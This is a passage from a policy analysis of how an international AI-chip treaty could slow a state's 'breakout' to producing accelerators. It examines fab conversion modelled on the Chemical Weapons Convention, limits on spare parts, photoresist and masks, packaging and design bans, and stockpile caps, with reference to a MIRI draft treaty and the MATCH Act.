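2. Inspectors visit within 90 days and recommend conditions to the members.
3. The conference of all members decides. If any member objects, the states concerned consult for up to 90 days first.
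4. The state and the inspectorate sign an agreement on the plant's use and monitoring. Conversion can't begin until they have signed.
5. Crews destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any features of the buildings that a normal civilian plant would not have. Inspectors watch.
6. For ten years after the conversion, inspectors can enter at any time, see every area and piece of equipment, and take samples. The state reports on the plant every year. The OPCW's Executive Council then decides what monitoring should continue.

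Original members had to finish within six years of the convention's start, and later members within six years of joining.

The rules also bar a converted plant from handling the most dangerous chemicals on the convention's lists, and require the Council's permission for any work that needs special equipment for highly toxic or corrosive substances. Otherwise an owner could keep the old weapons equipment by choosing a civilian product that needs it. A fab owner could likewise choose a 28 nm product to justify keeping immersion scanners.

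Some states temporarily converted weapons plants to destroy weapons instead. The convention also required that restarting production at these plants take at least as long as at a plant that was closed and under maintenance. A chip treaty could similarly set a minimum time for a converted fab to return to making advanced chips, such as a year, and require inspectors to certify that the fab meets it. The inspectors would need better evidence than the estimates above, perhaps from timing the crews who remove the tools.

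### How the conversions turned out

Fourteen states declared 97 chemical weapons production plants. By the end of 2023, the OPCW's head had certified 74 as destroyed and 23 as converted, according to OPCW (2025). The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2019) reports that the conversions were in five states and that the work at all 97 plants was complete by the end of 2018.

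Monitoring of converted chemical weapons plants has often outlasted the ten years. Inspectors certified Libya's last two conversions in 2010, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2010* (2011), and were still visiting two converted Libyan plants in 2024. NACWC, India's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, counts seven converted plants still under monitoring. The visits take little inspector time. The two in Libya took 25 of the 3,530 inspector-days that the OPCW spent on all inspections in 2024.

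Inspectors may not always get the access that the rules provide. Security restrictions prevented a third inspection of a former production plant, planned for Iraq in 2024, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024).

Syria shows why inspectors return to declared sites. In the same speech, the Director-General told members that Syria might have developed and produced chemical weapons on a full scale at two declared sites where it had reported no activity. Inspectors had found evidence there that Syria could not adequately explain. The count of 97 may not be final, because the UN Security Council heard in March 2026 that at least two more Syrian locations might have to be declared, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

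A fab is harder to convert irreversibly than a chemical weapons plant because only a few of its tools, such as EUV scanners, are specialised in the Chemical Weapons Convention's sense. Most etching, cleaning and deposition tools do ordinary work at many nodes. Requiring a converted fab to be no easier to turn back than a civilian factory would be a weak standard, because an ordinary civilian 28 nm fab is already fairly close to making accelerators.

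### Article VI, paragraph 3

The MIRI draft has much looser rules. Under Article VI, paragraph 3, the Coalition Technical Body oversees the decommissioning or repurposing of a chip plant and, "if done satisfactorily, this ends the monitoring requirement". The draft doesn't define "satisfactorily" or address what happens if the owner later installs new tools. Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty as a precedent for Article VI, but that treaty allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants, while their paragraph 3 allows none after conversion.

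If an owner converts a fab to 65 nm and starts buying immersion scanners and multi-patterning tools two years after the inspectors leave, the owner could describe them as tools for phone chips, which paragraph 6 lets members trade freely. EUV scanners would be harder to explain and might need the Executive Council's approval.

Other parts of the draft offer some protection. Paragraph 1 covers any plant "potentially producing AI chips", so a re-equipped fab should come back under monitoring, and members can demand a challenge inspection if they are suspicious. But both safeguards depend on someone noticing the new tools. Commercial data would be little help, because the OECD found that neither of the two main providers breaks down a fab's output by type of process. In some cases the data on Chinese fabs changed only after journalists had reported new investments.

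If the owner finished preparing a 7 nm line before anyone noticed, other states would have at most 31 weeks before the owner had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and far less time if AI wafers were already moving through the fab. Inspectors who visited every three months would probably see the first new scanners while crews were still installing them.

Negotiators could close most of the gap by rewriting paragraph 3. The owner of a converted fab would give notice before installing any scanner or other tool on an agreed list. Inspectors would keep the right to enter at any time, compare the tools with the conversion plan, and examine masks and part-finished wafers, including those on research lines. Four visits a year, each as short as those in Libya, would take about 50 inspector-days per fab, though a building with hundreds of tools might need more. A ten-year limit would be too short for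 a halt that Scher and colleagues think could last decades. Monitoring should continue as long as the cleanroom could house advanced tools.

### Keeping the cleanroom and the staff

Demolishing the fab would remove the risk of re-equipping it, but the added delay depends on what happened to the scanners. The industry association estimates that a new fab takes 18 to 24 months to build. If the scanners are intact in storage, demolition delays the state by that full period, because it must rebuild the cleanroom before installing them. If the state has to wait two years for new scanners, it can rebuild during the wait, so demolition adds almost no delay. Governments can therefore let the owner keep the building with little loss of breakout time if crews have destroyed the scanners and replacements are slow to arrive.

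The staff's skills are harder to assess. Technicians at a 28 nm or 65 nm fab still practise lithography, etching and finding defects every day, but not EUV exposure or making transistor fins. Over the years, the engineers who tuned the 5 nm process will retire or move to other companies, and the 12 weeks allowed for restoring the line would then be too short. Conversion may delay breakout more as the treaty gets older, unless the owner maintains these skills on a research line.

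Closing the fab would not erase those skills either. Its engineers would look for work, and a state outside the treaty or a secret project might hire them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union and Japan had the same worry, so they funded a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A converted fab keeps its engineers at a site that inspectors visit, and the sudden departure of its lithography team would be an early warning.

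## Controls on spare parts, photomasks and consumables

A fab that keeps all its tools still needs spare parts and materials to run. Engineers regularly replace worn mirrors, laser parts and seals, and every wafer uses up gases, chemicals and photoresist (the light-sensitive coating). If a treaty limits a state's stocks of these supplies, production will stop some time after foreign suppliers cut the state off.

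The tools also need constant maintenance, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes. ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines and swap parts.

### How long a stock lasts

**Run length = inventory ÷ consumption**

Inspectors would calculate how long the fab's stock of each item would last. The fab stops when it first runs out of an essential item that has no substitute. If it has 200 days of gases, 90 days of blank wafers and 30 days of EUV photoresist, it stops after 30 days, and a larger stock of gases would not keep it running longer.

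The inventory of parts that wear out includes the remaining life of those already installed. After breakout, a state that wants only accelerators can save materials by no longer processing wafers for phone chips, and it can take parts from idle tools to keep others running.

### What to limit

The table below gives rough figures for the reference fab, which has six EUV scanners. These figures are assumed from ordinary industry practice, so inspectors would need each fab's own records. The photoresist figure assumes 2 millilitres per coat.

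| Item | Use at full output | How long it keeps in storage |
|---|---|---|
| EUV collector mirrors | One per scanner every six months | Years |
| Tin droplet generators | One per EUV scanner every six weeks | Years |
| DUV laser chambers | One or two per scanner a year | Years |
| Pumps and seals | A rebuild every year or two | Years |
| EUV photoresist | 560 litres a month | 6 to 12 months, refrigerated |
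| Specialty gases | Continuous | One to three years if reactive, indefinitely for neon |
| Blank wafers | 20,000 a month, plus test wafers | A year or more, longer with cleaning |
| EUV mask blanks | 14 per chip design, plus spares | Years if sealed |
| EUV pellicles | One per mask every 10,000 wafers | Years |

The collector gathers EUV light from the tin plasma and slowly gets dirty. It is hard to make, but each one lasts so long that limiting spares would not lengthen breakout much. If the six collectors are half worn on the day of breakout, they have 18 scanner-months of life left. At Patel's scanner speed, that is enough to make about 63,000 wafers, or 2.3 million accelerators, without any spares.

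Droplet generators, which supply the tin, wear out sooner. On the same assumption, the six installed ones would last long enough to make about 530,000 accelerators. A ban on spares could therefore prevent a breakout to a million accelerators but not one to 100,000. It would work less well against China, which has already built its own EUV light sources.

DUV laser parts matter at every advanced fab, because DUV scanners print most layers even on a 5 nm chip. ChinaTalk names two usual suppliers of these lasers, ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, and a possible Chinese substitute, Beijing RSLaser. Pumps and seals are poor candidates for controls because many companies can make them.

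Photoresist looks more promising to control, because few companies make the EUV kind and it spoils too quickly for a state to build up a ten-year reserve. But the 2,800 wafers for 100,000 accelerators need only about 78 litres of EUV photoresist, which would fit in a large refrigerator. Expired photoresist may also still work, though with more defects, and poor yields barely slow a small breakout.

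Gases and blank wafers are easier to store for long periods. A fab can do without pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off masks, if it accepts more defects and inspects its masks more often. If it does use them, one set would last through a breakout to 100,000 accelerators.

### What 30 and 180 days of supplies allow

Suppose EUV photoresist is the scarcest item and deliveries stop on the day of breakout. If the reference fab has a 30-day stock, the state would start only the 20,000 wafers it has enough photoresist to complete. Running at full speed would use up the stock in 30 days and leave all the wafers incomplete, because each takes 14 weeks to finish.

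The table also includes a fab that is allowed to start only 1,170 wafers a month, the quota in the earlier example of a state with a tenth of the world's AI chips. Its idle tools are still in place, and its stock would last 30 or 180 days at the permitted rate. Neither fab contains any AI wafers at the start.

| Permitted stock | Wafers the state can finish | Accelerators | Weeks to the last accelerator |
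|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, full output | 20,000 | 720,000 | 28 |
| 180 days, full output | 120,000 | 4.3 million | 50 |
| 30 days, capped fab | 1,170 | 42,000 | 24 |
| 180 days, capped fab | 7,020 | 253,000 | 26 |

A stock limit alone is weak. To keep a fab running at full output from making 100,000 accelerators before its stock ran out, the limit would have to be about four days' supply, and any late shipment would stop the fab. To keep it below a million, the limit would be six weeks' supply, which is more practical.

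The limit works much better alongside a cap on wafer starts, which reduces the supplies that a fab can justify holding. Under both rules, a state with a 30-day stock could make well under 100,000 accelerators before finding more photoresist. The cap also has to cover wafers for phone chips, because they use the same photoresist.

### Photomasks

Photomasks aren't used up the way photoresist is, but a fab can't make an accelerator without the right set, which for the reference fab means 81 masks. A mask shop draws each pattern with electron beams, etches it, and then inspects and repairs the plate. If a writing machine takes 12 hours for each of the 14 EUV masks and six hours for each of the others, one machine needs about 24 days to write the set. Inspection at four hours a mask would take two weeks of machine time, but most of it would overlap with writing. If the last mask needs two weeks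 to go through the remaining steps, the complete set takes five or six weeks.

A state that already has a set of accelerator masks can start its first wafers at once, and it knows the masks make working chips. With a new set, a flaw that inspection missed might not show until the first wafers are tested months later.

The fab can start before the whole set of masks is finished, however. A wafer reaches a new masked layer only about every 29 hours, and one writing machine finishes a mask every seven hours on average. Once the first mask is ready, the mask shop can stay ahead of the wafers. So destroying the old masks delays breakout by only about two weeks if the state has its own mask shop, enough blanks and a proven design. A state that had always bought its masks abroad might have to build a mask shop first, which would take far longer. The treaty should therefore also cover mask-writing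 and mask-inspection machines.

A fab with no permission to make accelerators should have no accelerator masks, and inspectors would check its mask store for them. At a fab with an accelerator quota, the masks would be in joint custody, kept in a vault that opens only when an operator and an inspector both enter a code. Inspectors would release a set for an approved batch, compare the number of exposures with the number of wafers, and return the set to the vault.

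A vault inside the country protects photomasks only until the state decides to force it open. Inspectors could instead take a few masks from each set to a third state between production runs. Every layer needs its own mask, so this would delay the state nearly as long as removing the whole set, provided the missing masks include one for an early layer.

When the owner retires a chip design, crews would break its photomasks while inspectors matched the serial numbers. Inspectors would also have to account for backup sets and for every mask blank, each of which should end up as a mask, a reject or remaining stock. They can't confirm that the owner has deleted the pattern files, so the mask shop could still write the masks again.

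### What happened in China after 2022

The American export rules in force since October 2022 are a partial test of what happens when suppliers withdraw. They bar the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing advanced Chinese fabs, ChinaTalk reports. SMIC still introduced its N+2 and N+3 processes after the rules took effect.

This doesn't prove that a fab can manage without foreign support, because ASML and Tokyo Electron continued to service their machines in China. Tokyo Electron also makes etching and deposition tools, so SMIC still had a foreign supplier of tools that do some of the same work as the American ones. Nobody has yet seen what would happen to SMIC's scanners if ASML stopped servicing them.

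Chinese fabs have several ways to adapt. Most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's service engineers in China are local, and ChinaTalk expects fabs to hire them if the companies leave. Unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many parts. James writes that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in etching and deposition, but KLA specialises in inspection, so the comparison overstates their strength.

Forecasts of the effects of a full cutoff vary. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think the affected tools would stop working within a year, but doubts that the fabs would stop suddenly. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, says that Huawei's existing DUV machines could become obsolete "within a few years". In *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, TrendForce expects that efficiency and yield would fall gradually, and that other maintenance firms would struggle with the proprietary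 software and precision parts in high-end tools.

Ending service would not prevent the breakouts considered here, even if it halted production after only one year. The reference fab can process the wafers for 100,000 accelerators in about 14 weeks, and those for a million in about 20 weeks. Ending service would matter more against a state that planned to keep producing for years.

### The MATCH Act

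The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would also extend the American service ban to ASML and Tokyo Electron. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would require American officials to seek matching controls from allied governments. Those governments would license exports to listed Chinese fabs and the servicing of tools there, "with a licensing policy of denial". If they did not comply within 150 days, according to ChinaTalk, the United States would impose the controls itself, on the grounds that the tools contain American technology.

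An amendment narrowed the bill's countrywide ban on sales to China to one type of tool, immersion DUV scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The bill is stricter with SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Officials would normally refuse licences for spare parts, servicing and technical support for tools that these five companies already own.

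The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it, and in July the Senate was reportedly set to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee reportedly agreed to attach three export-control bills (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). These may not be the same three as in July.

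Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). If a treaty relies on suppliers to cut off a state after it breaks out, a similar dispute could delay the cutoff. The suppliers' governments should therefore agree in advance on what would trigger it.

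### Article VI, paragraph 4(b)

Article VI, paragraph 4(b) of the MIRI draft, which covers equipment transfers, could also control supplies. It requires the Executive Council's consensus for transfers within a member state as well as between members, so a Chinese toolmaker would need the Council's consent to supply a Chinese fab. Sales of AI chips to members, by contrast, have a presumption of approval.

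If a state withdraws, the presumption against sales to non-members in paragraph 4(c) would in effect stop its foreign supplies.

Article VI doesn't mention spare parts, servicing, masks or photoresist. If "equipment" means only complete tools, a state could import enough spare modules to assemble an extra scanner. Paragraph 1 does provide for monitoring of "key inputs" to chip production, and Scher and colleagues give EUV scanners as an example. An annex could add critical parts and materials to both paragraphs.

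The Council couldn't vote on every delivery because fabs receive supplies constantly. Voting on each one would also let the United States and China veto each other's repairs. It would be better for the Council to approve a yearly supply schedule for each fab and leave individual shipments to the inspectorate. Suppliers would automatically stop deliveries to any state that gave notice of withdrawal or expelled the inspectors.

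### Hoarding and substitutes

Controls give a state a reason to stockpile supplies or make its own. TrendForce expects Chinese fabs to stockpile parts before the MATCH Act takes effect. ASML argues that a cutoff would defeat its purpose by speeding up China's toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has an interest in saying this because it earns about a fifth of its revenue in China, but China's progress in etching and deposition makes the argument believable.

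Inspectors can count what is in the fab, so they can limit hoarding in a way that export officials can't. For durable parts, they could require the owner to return a worn collector or laser chamber for each new one, and they could check deliveries against the suppliers' records. Before the treaty took effect, owners would have to declare their existing spares and give up any above the limit.

Photoresist is harder to track because most of it spins off the wafer as waste. If the reference fab overstated its use of EUV photoresist by 10%, it could put aside 56 litres a month. In six weeks it would have enough for 100,000 accelerators. Inspectors would need flow meters on the coating machines as well as delivery records.

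A treaty gives companies less reason to develop substitutes than an export ban does, because they can keep importing parts as long as their state complies. Governments may still pay for substitutes as insurance. Negotiators should therefore concentrate on scanner parts and EUV photoresist, and review the list of controlled items as new suppliers appear. Limits on pumps, seals and ordinary etching parts would burden fabs but delay breakout very little.

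Small stocks also expose civilian production to accidents. An earthquake at a photoresist plant or a closed shipping route could stop a compliant fab, with effects well beyond its owner. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that suddenly ending ASML's support for CXMT and YMTC would reduce their output and raise the price of memory for consumer devices and servers. A treaty could establish a shared emergency reserve in a third state, with the photoresist replaced every few months. Inspectors could then send supplies to a compliant fab within days, while a state that broke out would have no access to the reserve.

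## Limits on in-country design and packaging

A fab can make processors for months from its own supplies, but the processors can't run AI until somebody packages them with memory. If a treaty kept packaging or memory production out of every country with an advanced fab, a state that seized or repurposed its fab would accumulate wafers it couldn't use until it had built the missing stage.

China has had a version of this problem since the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis was calling HBM the bottleneck in Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, only about 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. About 510,000 more will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The other 750,000 will use slower memory instead, and this substitution is the main way around a limit of this kind.

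### Joining processors to memory

HBM exchanges data with the processor over thousands of very fine wires, too many for an ordinary circuit board. Packaging plants therefore put both on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries only wiring. The original version of TSMC's CoWoS process ("chip on wafer on substrate") works roughly like this:

1. A fab etches deep holes into a blank wafer, fills them with copper and prints layers of copper wiring on top. The wafer now holds a few dozen interposers.
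2. Bonding machines place tested processor dies and HBM stacks on each interposer and join them through tiny solder bumps.
3. Other machines fill the gaps with resin and grind the back of the wafer until the copper in the holes shows.
4. A saw separates the modules. Each goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board, and then to final test.

Few of these packaging tools are unusual. TechSpot names two Taiwanese firms, GPTC and Scientech, as likely suppliers of the wet benches and spin processors that clean and coat the wafers. The interposer's wires are coarse enough for a 65 nm fab to print, so a fab converted to 65 nm could make interposers for a breakout. A packaging ban would have to cover interposer production and the bonding machines, because most of the other equipment has ordinary uses.

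Substrates are a separate bottleneck. Nvidia is paying suppliers to add substrate, packaging and test capacity that will arrive in 2027 and 2028, according to Uko (2026) in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*.

### Who can package accelerators in 2026

TrendForce relays investors' estimates that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, with another 50,000 to 60,000 at contract packaging firms. If an interposer for an H100-type accelerator takes up 1,600 square millimetres, about 26 fit on a wafer. A hundred thousand accelerators would need about 3,850 packaging wafers, which TSMC could process in less than a day at that capacity. Even a pilot line of 1,000 wafers a month could package that many accelerators in four months, so a treaty aimed at small breakouts would have to ban domestic packaging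 outright.

Taiwan has most of this packaging capacity and most of the advanced fabs, so whoever controlled the island would have both fabrication and packaging. The United States is closer to the separation such a treaty would need. TSMC makes advanced wafers in Arizona, but Nellis and Cherney of Reuters reported in April 2026 that many of the chips go back to Taiwan for packaging. The separation is incomplete because Intel has a packaging plant in New Mexico. SemiAnalysis considers Intel's newest method, EMIB-T, the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators.

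China has its own packaging industry, which Asia Times describes as relatively immune to American technology controls. One company, SJ Semiconductor, had about 85% of the Chinese market for interposer-type packaging in 2024 and about 8% of the world market, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). If its capacity was also about 8% of TSMC's at the time, it could have packaged 100,000 accelerators in five or six weeks. A packaging ban would require China to close working plants, and a ban on HBM production would hurt it more.

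### How long a new line takes

The fastest recent project started with an existing building. TSMC bought a display factory in southern Taiwan in August 2024, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024). TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant* reported that the company planned to install 2,000 machines between April 2025 and the end of that year. Small-scale production was also due by the end of 2025, about 16 months after the purchase.

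New buildings take longer. TSMC began building a packaging plant at Chiayi in May 2024 (TrendForce, *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan, Projected to Nearly Triple*, 2024). The first part was due to start production in 2026. Archaeological finds delayed the other part to 2027 (TrendForce, *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging*, 2025). In October 2025, the American packaging firm Amkor expected to finish its first Arizona plant in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028 (3D InCites, 2025).

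Even if a state ordered its tools on the first day, suppliers would need at least seven to nine months to deliver them, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

The next table applies these times to the reference fab. The state builds its packaging line while the first wafers are in the fab. Their dies are ready for packaging in week 16, and packaging and final test take eight more weeks. The new line can handle 5,000 wafers a month, enough for 130,000 accelerators. HBM is assumed to be available. The 13 weeks for installing and testing the tools is a guess.

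| Packaging line | Weeks until it works | Weeks to 100,000 accelerators | Weeks to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already running, at the fab's full rate | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| Tools already in the country | 13 | 27 | 57 |
| Existing building, tools on order | 48 | 59 | 89 |
| Existing building, at TSMC's pace | 70 | 81 | 111 |
| New building | 110 | 121 | 151 |

A ban on domestic packaging could therefore delay a small breakout by eight months to almost two years, longer than sealed storage of every EUV scanner would. The delay depends heavily on the tools. In the second row, a state that kept bonding machines for other products would have its packaging line ready before the fab produced its first dies.

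The fab can also keep making dies during the delay. At 720,000 processors a month, the state would have stockpiled millions of dies by the time the packaging line opened, and could then turn them into accelerators as fast as it could add bonding machines.

### Doing without HBM

Those delays apply only if the state insists on HBM. Conventional packaging puts the processor straight onto a substrate, with memory chips beside it on a circuit board. It can't connect HBM, but it works with the memory used in phones and graphics cards.

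Half of Huawei's accelerators for 2026 use something like this. The Ascend 950PR has 128 GB of memory, as much as the older 910C, but Epoch AI puts its bandwidth at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input. Prefill requires far more calculation per byte fetched from memory than writing the answer does. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia also announced a prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, with graphics-card memory and no CoWoS packaging.

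Much of AI training resembles prefill in this respect, so such chips could probably train models too, though more slowly. They would do worse at reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many long answers during training.

If each of these accelerators does half the useful work of an H100, the reference fab would have to make 200,000 to match 100,000 H100s, which would take four more days. Matching a million H100s would take about 36 weeks instead of 30. If the state has a suitable design and masks ready, a packaging ban therefore adds one to six weeks, not the eight months or more in the table.

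Other designs avoid HBM but need many more chips. Nvidia's Groq 3 chip keeps its data in 500 MB of very fast memory on the processor. Nvidia's rack of 256 chips holds 128 GB of this memory, the same amount as one Ascend 950PR. Storing a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 2,000 chips, and training it would take several times more. Samsung makes the chip on a 4 nm process, and it is in full-scale production, according to SamMobile (2026). But Nvidia sells it to run models alongside HBM accelerators, not to replace them.

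Qualcomm's Dragonfly AI200 uses the type of memory found in phones and still reaches a bandwidth of 414 terabytes a second per rack. TechRadar describes the memory as stacked above the accelerators, so a ban that mentioned only interposers would not cover it. The ban's definition of packaging should include any method of stacking dies.

A state could also make many small processors, package them conventionally and link them by network. Huawei has gone furthest with this, with a system of 8,192 chips due at the end of 2026 and one of 15,488 planned for late 2027. Epoch AI notes that distant chips in such a system share congested links, so performance depends heavily on software. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Networking compensates for small processors better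 than for slow memory, because each chip still needs data from its own memory.

### What a design limit could mean

Negotiators may want to limit design as well, because a ready-made design without HBM would undo most of the effect of a packaging ban. They could forbid all new accelerator designs, have a third party hold design files in escrow and release them only for approved production, or let fabs make only processors on an approved list.

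Article VIII of the MIRI draft comes closest to the first option. Paragraph 1(c) restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI chips or their components, and paragraph 1(d) restricts the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips". The inspectorate's Research Controls division would class each activity as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled activities could continue under monitoring. Scher and colleagues want to keep hidden projects from gaining new ways to make untracked chips, and they note that efficient chips draw less power, which makes a data center easier to conceal.

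The wording leaves a gap for breakout. A state that replaced the HBM connections on an existing accelerator with connections for graphics memory would be designing a slower chip, so paragraph 1(d) might not apply. Copying TSMC's packaging method would probably not count as an advancement in fabrication either. To close the gap, the annex could restrict any new accelerator design, including one that only adapts an old chip to different memory or a different fab.

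An approved list would do more. If every processor on it could connect only to HBM, the dies would be useless without advanced packaging, and the long delays in the table would apply again. Engineers would need perhaps a year to redesign a large chip for other memory and check the new design. Graphics processors are the obvious problem, because the biggest ones already have matrix circuits and run on ordinary memory. The list would have to leave them out or limit their size, which would somewhat disadvantage gamers and film studios.

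### Why files are harder to control than machines

A complete chip layout fits on a few hard drives. An engineer can copy it before the originals go into escrow, and inspectors cannot prove that no copy exists. The mask shop that serves a fab also has the pattern files for every chip the fab has produced, so the country with the fab usually has the designs too, regardless of who drew them. Bonding machines are easier to track because each is a physical object with a serial number.

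Old designs also stay useful. A state that broke out with the H100 would lose efficiency but no time, so a ban on new designs would not slow a state that already has a good design for its own fab. Nvidia had its first Groq chip ready three months after licensing the technology. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* reasonably assumes that Groq had done most of the work before the deal. A state with stolen or hoarded design files would also start with most of the work done.

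Limits on chip design delay breakout most when a state's existing designs weren't made for its own fab's process. A layout drawn for TSMC's process won't work on SMIC's, and adapting it means redoing much of the physical design. Design teams would also lose practice over a decade or two under the limits.

### Checking packaging and design

Inspectors can check a packaging ban by looking for interposer wafers, bonding machines and deliveries of large substrates. They can also count processor dies as they leave the country and again at the packaging plant abroad. Factories that make HBM or camera sensors are harder to check because they use similar etching and bonding tools, so they would need regular visits.

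Koopmanschap and Barten rely on there being few packaging plants, but the number is growing. According to TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026), Chinese companies announced nearly ten major advanced packaging projects between May and July 2026, though some are for car chips.

Design work is much harder to observe. Article IX of the MIRI draft provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while the relevant hardware companies have around a million employees. They suggest monitoring semiconductor companies instead of individuals. If the treaty used a list of approved chip designs, inspectors could skip most of this monitoring and compare the photomasks at the fab with the approved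 files.

### Dependence on other states

A state without its own packaging or memory production depends on the countries that have it, even if it follows every rule. The country hosting the packaging plants could hold back finished accelerators in a trade dispute, or demand concessions for releasing them. Chinese companies already face this kind of dependence with HBM, and on the grey market they typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere pay for it, according to TrendForce.

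Governments are spending heavily to avoid such dependence. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, in wafer fabs, packaging plants and a research center on one site. Amkor has raised its Arizona investment to $12 billion and aims to complete a second phase by the end of 2029, according to Pulse 2.0's *Amkor Technology Expands Arizona Advanced Packaging Investment To $12 Billion*. In China, the memory maker CXMT planned to begin mass production of HBM3 in 2026, and three toolmakers are developing machines to assemble the stacks, Tom's Hardware reports. A treaty signed before 2028 could stop some of these plants from opening, rather than having to close them later.

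Negotiators could make the dependence less risky by giving each major power a stage that the others need, so that a state that cut off another could be cut off in return. But some stages are harder to rebuild than others. A state that has given up packaging can rebuild it in one to two years, while a state that has given up its fab also needs scanners and a working process.

Alliances are a bigger difficulty. If the fabs are in the United States, the packaging plants in Taiwan and the memory makers in South Korea, no one state can break out alone, but the three together have everything they need. China would treat them as one party, so dividing the work among them would do little to reassure it. To reassure both sides, some of the packaging for American chips, and some for Chinese ones, would have to be in countries that neither side could count on to help it break out.

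## Limits on stocks of accelerators, unfinished chips and memory

Dividing chip production among several countries delays a breakout only if the state has no reserve of chips or parts. Stockpiled accelerators are ready to use, and stored processor dies with enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) need only packaging. A treaty can limit these stocks, much as the Iran deal limited enriched uranium to 300 kg.

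### How much time a reserve saves

In the breakout formula, every finished accelerator in reserve is one fewer for the fab to make. Stored dies and memory save the 14 weeks that wafer processing takes. The table compares three cases for a target of 100,000 accelerators. The right-hand column is for a state whose fab and packaging line can handle only 1,170 wafers a month, the quota in the earlier example of a state with a tenth of the world's AI chips.

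| What the state holds at the start | Weeks, reference fab | Weeks, 1,170 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 34 |
| 50,000 finished accelerators | 24 | 29 |
| Tested dies and HBM for 100,000 | 9 | 18 |

A reserve of 50,000 accelerators shortens breakout with the reference fab by only two days, because the other 50,000 the state needs still spend 24 weeks in processing, packaging and testing. But the state has half its target on the first day, and other governments may not be willing to wait until it has the rest. The reserve saves more time when production is slow.

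Stockpiled dies and memory save the most time when the state has both in matching quantities. If it has the dies but must start HBM from blank wafers, it needs about five months, the time Epoch AI allows from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator. That is only three or four weeks faster than with no reserve. Stockpiled HBM without dies saves no time if the state could otherwise get memory within 16 weeks.

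Limiting only HBM would be risky, however, because some dies also work with slower memory. Huawei uses the same processor die in both versions of its Ascend 950, one with HBM and one without. Negotiators should limit dies as well.

None of these limits affects accelerators already running in monitored data centers. A state with a tenth of the world's AI chips has far more than 100,000 installed and could seize them. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues suggests addressing this with hardware that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. Without some such measure, limits on reserves matter mainly for states that have few installed accelerators or need more than they have installed.

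### What inspectors have to count

A stock limit has to cover every stage from the fab to the data center. The times below are for the reference fab and exclude the few days needed to produce the whole quantity.

| Stock | Weeks until finished | Amount for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators outside monitored sites | 0 | 100,000 |
| Modules partway through packaging | Up to 8 | 100,000 |
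| Tested bare dies | 8 | 100,000 |
| Processed wafers | 10 | 2,800 |
| Wafers still in the fab | 10 to 24 | 2,800 |
| HBM stacks (16 GB) | 8, with dies | 500,000 |

Nvidia and AMD already keep similar accounts, dividing their inventory into raw materials, work in process and finished goods. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate how many chips are waiting for packaging. Manufacturing partners hold all of Google's and Amazon's finished-chip inventory, so a treaty should count stocks by location, regardless of who owns them.

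Inspectors are unlikely to find a hidden reserve by searching. A hundred thousand H100-size dies would cover about 80 square metres if laid flat, but they would fit in a large cupboard if stacked in trays. Satellites and power records would not reveal stored accelerators either, because chips in a warehouse need neither cooling nor much electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that satellites find data centers mainly by their cooling equipment, and that power records show their steady demand.

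### Why work in progress can't be zero

A fab that makes any AI chips always has some unfinished ones:

**Wafers in the fab = wafers started per month × cycle time in months**

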